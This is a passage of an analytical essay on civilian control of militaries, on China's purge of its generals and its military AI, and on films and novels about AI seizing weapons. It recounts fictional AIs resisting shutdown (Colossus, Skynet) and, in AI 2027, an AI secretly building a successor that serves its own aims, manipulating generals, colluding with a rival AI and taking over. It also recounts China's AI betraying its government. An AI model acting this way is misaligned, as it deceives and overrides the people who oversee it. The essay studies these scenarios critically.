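The official explanation is corruption and disloyalty. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two generals had formed cliques, been "disloyal and dishonest to the Party" and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. In January the army's newspaper had accused them of having "trampled" on the chairman responsibility system, which comes close to accusing them of defying Xi. The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that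 Zhang had leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, but the official notice did not mention it.

Corruption and disloyalty are hard to separate here, because officers who sell promotions also build a following. The corruption charges are believable given the army's history, but they don't explain why Xi moved against these men when he did, after trusting Zhang enough to keep him on past retirement age. Analysts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *China's top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026) think Xi wants the military to be both reformed and loyal. The wider campaign gives some support to the official account, since the October expulsions reported in Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials* included a former securities regulator, who commanded no troops and so posed no military threat.

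Others see Xi as insecure. Chen Pokong, a US-based critic of the party, argues that the unfilled posts reflect unresolved power struggles, and points out that Xi has also removed officials from his own inner circle. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* carried Chen's view from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party, which is a reason for some caution. In the same article Su Tzu-yun, a Taiwanese defence researcher, suggests that the vacancies could strengthen Xi's control while weakening the commission. Both could be right, because a leader may be strong enough to remove any general and still fear the replacements.

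None of the removed commanders is known to have resisted, which is good evidence of Xi's control in peacetime but much weaker evidence of how the army would behave in a losing war or a succession crisis. James Char, a scholar in Singapore, expects daily operations to continue, with second-line officers filling the gaps mostly on an interim basis, according to Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026). In August, CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that many senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. Acting commanders who hope to be confirmed have a strong reason to agree with their superiors.

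### How the army obtains AI

Military-civil fusion is the party's policy of making civilian companies, universities and laboratories contribute to military power, and making the military contribute to civilian development. Xi raised it to a national strategy in the mid-2010s and chairs the party commission that directs it. The purge has reached this system too. According to The Tribune, the party expelled Lei Fanpei, the executive deputy director of that commission's office, along with former heads of the state companies that build missiles, warships and nuclear technology.

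Much of what outsiders can see of military-civil fusion looks more like ordinary purchasing than like Beijing ordering companies to serve the army. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence groups were the leading suppliers, but 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and most of the 338 that won two or more were companies with no declared state ownership.

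More than three-quarters of the winners received only one contract, so few of them could have had much influence over the army. *China's Military AI Wish List*, the centre's 2026 study of the army's purchase requests, describes requests for tools that speed up command decisions, combine sensor data and steer unmanned vehicles. Both studies rely on public notices, so they leave out secret contracts and can't show whether a system worked or reached a combat unit.

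The army can also get capable models without a contract, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found a dozen army tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek. By then Norinco, a state arms maker, had unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to carry out support tasks on its own.

A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon is unlikely in China. A company that has published its model's weights can't withdraw them or see what the army does with them, and an executive who publicly refused the party would risk far more than losing a contract. This removes the danger that a company could veto military uses of AI, but also a possible source of public warning about them.

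### Loyal machines and useful ones

Chinese officers have written about AI in command for years. Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College has described a coming battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for humans to follow. Party and army publications also carry complaints about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions in battle. Software that advises commanders has an obvious appeal for a force that has not fought a major war since 1979.

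The same literature contains plenty of doubt about AI. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of 59 Chinese-language journal articles, found that experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that people could not understand or trust. In 2025, articles in the army's newspaper argued that AI should assist commanders and leave the decisions to them. Another warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately.

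These writers mostly discuss whether AI is reliable, not whether it is loyal to the party. The two questions overlap, because a system that an enemy has corrupted is both unreliable and disloyal. But a reliable system might still serve the general who configured it instead of the party. The party does demand political conformity from civilian AI. Rules issued in 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. But filtering a chatbot's output is much easier than ensuring that a military system will obey the party when two commanders both claim its authority.

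In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a National Defence University college had built an AI "commander" to replace the supreme commander in simulated wars. They kept it in the laboratory, which suggests that the army accepts AI command in simulations but not over real forces. Command of the real forces belongs to the party's commission.

### Would a distrustful leader delegate to AI?

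Xi's distrust of his generals could lead him to embrace military AI. Software does not take bribes or build a following, and it could let him see what units are doing without going through several layers of officers. In Feaver's terms, this would raise the chance of detecting disobedience, which Xi has shown he will punish.

The opposite prediction is that Xi will refuse to delegate to systems he can't inspect. The party's history with nuclear warheads supports this prediction, since it accepted slower forces in exchange for tighter control. To delegate, Xi would also have to trust the people who build and configure the software, and he has just expelled many leaders of the defence industry.

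A simple calculation shows why distrust can lead to either choice. Suppose ten senior commanders each have a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot, and the plot needs at least five of them. If they decide independently, the plot has about a 0.16 per cent chance of getting enough support. Suppose instead that one AI system runs all ten commands and has a 2 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. The leader is then about 12 times as likely to lose control as with the ten commanders, even though the AI is only a fifth as likely to be disloyal as any one of them.

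The result reverses if the generals belong to a clique. If all ten would follow one patron, and he has a 10 per cent chance of rebelling, the single AI system is safer. A leader should therefore prefer AI only if he thinks his commanders are a faction rather than rivals of one another. The party accuses Zhang and Liu of "forming cliques", among other offences. If Xi believes that charge, AI should look more attractive to him than the nuclear precedent suggests.

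Xi Jinping will most likely use AI heavily to monitor and advise officers, and much more cautiously to give orders. In November 2024 he and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi gave up little by agreeing, because no one can verify the commitment and he has every reason to keep the decision for himself. In United Nations talks, China has defined the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify.

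A war over Taiwan would test this division. Inexperienced acting commanders might refer every hard decision to Beijing, where a two-member commission could not handle them all quickly. Xi would then have to let either officers or software decide. If officers were afraid to reject the software's advice, letting them decide would be little different from letting the software decide.

### What outsiders cannot see

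Nobody outside a small circle in Beijing knows whether Zhang Youxia disobeyed Xi, plotted against him or merely became too powerful. Foreign analysts infer a general's fall from missed meetings, then wait months for an official notice that gives few details. They also can't tell how far AI has entered China's nuclear warning system, whether party committees review its recommendations, or who can change its instructions. Evidence of even open defiance can stay hidden for decades. The video of General Xu Qinxian's trial for refusing to lead troops into Beijing in 1989 became public about 35 years later. If a commander quietly switched off an AI system, there would be much less evidence to leak.

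## How fiction depicts soldiers, governments and thinking machines

Armed forces can hide an officer's defiance for decades, so most people have probably learned more about such defiance from films and novels than from real cases. In older stories, either generals escape civilian control, or a computer does after a government puts it in charge of weapons. Newer stories add AI companies and AI that obeys the wrong person.

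### Generals against presidents

*Seven Days in May*, a 1962 novel by the reporters Fletcher Knebel and Charles Bailey that John Frankenheimer filmed in 1964, is about a planned coup in Washington. An unpopular president has signed a nuclear disarmament treaty with the Soviet Union. General James Scott, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thinks the treaty will leave the country defenceless and plots with other commanders to remove the president. They have set up a secret unit in Texas to seize the telephone and broadcasting networks, and plan to act during a military exercise. Scott recruits the commanders with coded messages that look like bets on a horse race.

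Scott's aide, a Marine colonel named Casey, also dislikes the treaty, but he reports the plot because he thinks officers have no right to fight a decision by elected leaders. An admiral who refused to join signs a statement about the plot, and the plotters resign without a shot being fired. The story fits Singh's account of coups fairly well, since the plotters need to control broadcasting and anyone they approach might report them.

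Zenou (2021), in *John F. Kennedy's Warning to the Republic*, traces the novel to an interview with Air Force general Curtis LeMay, who accused Kennedy of cowardice for abandoning the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a single general, Jack D. Ripper, sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union because he believes that communists are poisoning Americans through their drinking water. He uses an emergency plan that lets a lower commander order a nuclear strike if a surprise attack has killed the country's leaders. The president is astonished that such a plan exists, and another general reminds him that he approved it. The president can't recall the bombers because their radios reject any message without a three-letter code that only Ripper knows.

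Almost everyone else in the film obeys orders, which makes things worse. When the president sends soldiers to capture Ripper, Ripper's men shoot at them because he has warned that the enemy may wear American uniforms. A British officer works out the recall code, but one bomber has a damaged radio and drops its bomb. This sets off a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can switch off, and which the Soviet government had not yet announced. Kubrick exaggerated how far down the ranks the authority to use nuclear weapons went, but Eisenhower had given a few commanders advance permission, which the government still kept secret when the film came out.

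### Computers in charge of weapons

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles because a machine won't panic or lose its temper. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can tamper with it, but this also prevents its owners from switching it off. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile, and the governments give in.

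Military technicians then try to disarm the missiles one at a time while pretending to do routine maintenance. Officers have often practised this kind of shirking on civilians, but Colossus notices and blows up two missiles in their silos. In Feaver's terms, it is almost certain to detect and punish disobedience. It finally declares itself ruler of the world and argues that it is only doing its job, since people built it to prevent war.

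*WarGames* (1983) opens with two Air Force officers receiving an order to launch their missile, not knowing it is a drill. The senior officer refuses to turn his key until he has spoken to somebody by telephone, and his junior points a pistol at him. After 22 per cent of missile commanders fail the test, officials replace the crews with a computer. A teenager looking for new games dials into it and starts a simulated nuclear war. The computer presents the simulation to the generals as a real attack and searches for the launch codes to finish the game. It stops only after playing through every possible war and finding that nobody wins.

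By replacing the missile crews, the officials in the film gain little deterrence and lose the people who might question a false order. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles at the time. If 22 per cent of them had stayed in their silos, about 780 would still have been available, which is plenty to deter an attack.

The simulated attack had a real precedent. In November 1979 a training programme made the computers at the air defence headquarters display a massive Soviet strike, and officers took several minutes to work out that it was false. A similar failure occurred in 2026, when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because people mistook invented material in an AI-written report for genuine military intelligence.

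The Terminator films are mostly about killer robots from the future, but they also explain how Skynet, the computer system that controls the robots, got its power. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the company Cyberdyne sells the armed forces computers that fly bombers without crews. The bombers perform so well that Congress funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence. When its frightened operators try to turn it off, Skynet attacks Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill them.

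In *Terminator 3* (2003), no officer rebels. Humans lose control because a general with well-founded doubts obeys a superior who is in a hurry. A computer virus is crippling military networks, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs presses the general in charge of Skynet to connect it to them. The general is reluctant but gives way, not knowing that Skynet spread the virus itself. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their release creates a milder form of the same pressure to move quickly.

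### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain. The Pentagon hires OpenBrain in late 2026, but slow procurement delays the work. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. Officials later ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres.

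That October, a whistleblower reveals signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. A committee of company leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to keep using it, with China only two months behind. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, points out that the committee's members would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor to serve Agent-4's interests. The successor convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and offers better ones. The commanders are uncomfortable about removing people from military decisions, but they do it and deploy the AI themselves, so it never has to persuade soldiers to mutiny. China's AI wins the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs then arrange a sham peace and merge their aims in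 a new system, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 in favor of slowing down. Researchers shut down Agent-4 and build models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close five rival projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A committee of perhaps 10 to 20 executives and officials now controls the strongest AI in the world. Some members dream of seizing power for themselves, but they fear that their allies, or the AI, would betray them.

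The committee's AI stays loyal, but China's AI secretly offers to betray its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. When large protests break out in China around 2030, the AI sabotages the party's attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, with help from drones, and then elections. In 1989 the party could replace General Xu with another commander, but in this story it has no replacement for its AI.

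The story ends with a world government under obvious American control and a small group still commanding the AI, although readers may welcome the elections. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say this ending is a forecast, not a recommendation.

An appendix on power grabs also suggests that military AI could stay out of a genuinely unclear constitutional crisis and leave the matter to human soldiers. That would prevent a machine from deciding who is president, but would also favour whichever side had more human troops nearby.

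### An obedient AI and a rogue one

Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the novel *Red Heart* (2025) about an AI designed to accept correction. According to Corrections Bookstore's page for the book, a character named Chen Bai poses as an AI safety expert to enter a secret Chinese government laboratory and pass its research to the CIA. There he meets Yunna, the first AGI. Her makers have trained her to let one person, her "principal", understand and change her.

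*I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, an online review, describes a scene in which Bai says something embarrassing and asks Yunna not to tell her principal. She replies that she will report both the remark and the request for secrecy. This honesty makes it harder for her to deceive her principal, but also makes her an ideal informer.

Yunna has something close to singular loyalty, and the novel's difficult question is who should be her principal. Another review, the Bayesian Investor blog's *Red Heart* (2025), called the discussion of obedience to several people frustratingly brief and criticized the story for implying, without much argument, that only a few people may be able to control the leading AI. One reader thought it absurd that an employee would discuss moral philosophy so frankly with a Communist Party boss, but Harms replied that several Chinese readers had found the book broadly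 authentic.

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another. Advisers urge the American president to destroy the other arsenals before the Entity can use them. She refuses and takes her own missiles offline. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs dies protecting her from one of the Entity's human followers.

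The takeover is hard to believe, because nuclear states use separate systems and often keep them off public networks. The advisers' reaction is more plausible. A leader might well consider striking first if they thought an enemy was about to lose control of its missiles or gain control of everyone else's.

### How the plots differ from real disputes

In 1963, the year Frankenheimer shot his film, Kennedy signed a real treaty with the Soviet Union that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. According to Zenou, most of the military initially opposed it. The Joint Chiefs responded with ordinary political bargaining rather than a coup plot, and got much of what they wanted. They supported the treaty after winning promises of more underground testing and continued funding for the weapons laboratories.

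This kind of bargaining is dull on screen, so writers prefer a coup that happens on a particular day. The Lowy Institute's *When confidence becomes policy* defends this preference, arguing that fiction compresses time and so reveals mechanisms that paperwork and process hide in a real crisis. That is true of a missile alert, but in military AI the paperwork is often the mechanism itself. For example, Hegseth's board can waive a testing rule at a monthly meeting, and software can replace an official who approves flights.

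*AI 2027* does better than the films here because it includes procurement delays, security clearances and committee votes, but it still missed some of what happened. In the story, the Pentagon starts buying directly from the leading company in late 2026, whereas the real contracts with four companies came in July 2025. *AI 2027* also avoids a court battle by having rival chief executives cooperate with the government, though it concedes in a note that their resistance would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Anthropic did resist in court, but over contract terms rather than a takeover.

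All of these works also include a recognisable moment when control is lost, but an armed force that comes to depend on AI through a series of ordinary purchases may never have such a moment.

### Presidents who took fiction seriously

Kennedy read *Seven Days in May* before publication and said that a coup "could happen". Zenou reports that Kennedy wanted the film made, in the words of his adviser Arthur Schlesinger, "as a warning to the generals". Kirk Douglas, who produced it and played Casey, hesitated until Kennedy approached him at a banquet. WETA's *The Movie That JFK Wanted Made, But Didn't Live to See* (2014) quotes Frankenheimer later recalling that Kennedy wanted the film, and DGA's *DVD Classics* adds that the press secretary, Pierre Salinger, passed this on.

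The White House let the crew film a riot outside its gates. Zenou says the Pentagon refused permits because Frankenheimer would not submit the script, whereas TCM's *Seven Days in May* says the film-makers knew it was futile to ask. Frankenheimer hid a camera in a van and filmed Douglas, dressed as a colonel, walking into the Pentagon past a guard who let him through.

Kennedy clearly hoped the film would influence people, but there is little evidence that it did. He died three months before its release, and no officer is known to have behaved differently because of it.

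The evidence for *WarGames* is much stronger. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* recounts that at a White House meeting on June 8, 1983, he put down his index cards and described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers.

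Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan (2016) writes that Reagan's question led to a series of studies and, 15 months later, to NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security. Reagan might eventually have signed a similar directive without the film, because specialists had warned about the danger since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the film's writers. So the film seems to have brought an existing warning to a president who had not heard it.

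The directive also affected civilian control in a way the film did not suggest, by giving the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting civilian agencies' computers. Many in Congress disliked giving a military agency that power, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that moved responsibility for most unclassified systems to a civilian standards bureau. The directive did not address the question in the film's opening scene, whether to replace officers with a machine.

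Claims about later leaders are weaker. Harms (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, repeats a report that Joe Biden grew concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible*. The aide who watched the 2023 film with him suggested that it added to worries he already had. Harms writes novels in the hope of changing minds, so he has a reason to favour such stories, though he admits that some of the connections may be coincidence. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. Nobody has shown that it changed any of his decisions, and the administration has since told the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

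### Science fiction and public opinion

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and newspapers often illustrate the subject with pictures from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects public opinion of these weapons, and described the work for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked Americans which films about armed AI they had seen and whether they opposed autonomous weapons. They also reminded a randomly chosen group of respondents about science fiction before asking about the weapons.

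People who had watched more of the frightening films were more likely to oppose the weapons. The reminder had little effect overall, but it strengthened opposition among those who watched a lot of science fiction.

The experiment randomized only the reminder, so it can show cause and effect only for that part. People who already distrust military machines may enjoy films that reflect that distrust. A brief reminder is also a weak test of what a lifetime of films might do. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that opposition stayed about the same whether she called the weapons "killer robots" or used a neutral term. She concluded that the campaign was using an existing fear, not creating one.

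These results concern the public, which rarely decides what an army buys, but officers read fiction too. Jacobsen reports in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* that many commanders told subordinates to read *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole about a Chinese attack on Hawaii. Singer and Cole now run Useful Fiction, a company that writes stories for clients including the US armed services and NATO.

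### Stories as tests and as forecasts

Writing a story can expose a weakness in a plan because the author has to say what each person does next. Lawfare discusses "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. The *AI 2027* team did this in its 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have companies reveal everything about their AI except the weights.

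The same method works for testing safeguards on automated forces. Suppose a law requires two officers to approve any use of armed drones in Washington, with an exception if an attack has cut their communications. A writer looking for a story would soon think of a general who cuts the communications himself, as the Soviet coup plotters cut Gorbachev's in 1991. Congress could then narrow the exception before anyone exploited it.

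But fiction can also hide weaknesses. Jacobsen, an Air Force colonel, compared *Ghost Fleet* with two other novels about a war between the United States and China. In all three, cyberweapons and autonomous machines have almost magical abilities, and the war ends only through an unlikely twist. An officer who learned about AI from these books might expect far too much of it. Jacobsen argues that readers should question a novel's assumptions as they would a policy paper's, especially if the novelist hopes to influence policy.

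Vivid detail also makes a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would follow. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

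Readers can make the same mistake with *AI 2027*. For its race ending to happen, China must steal a model, a committee must ignore a warning, an AI must hide its aims, generals must deploy it, and two rival AIs must strike a deal. If each of these five steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The real chance could be much lower, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that much of their work is guesswork.

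However, the general danger can be more likely than any one plot. An AI could gain control of weapons without any theft by China, and a president could lose control of the armed forces without a General Scott. Estimating the combined probability of all these routes requires evidence about coups, institutions and real AI systems, which no single story can provide.
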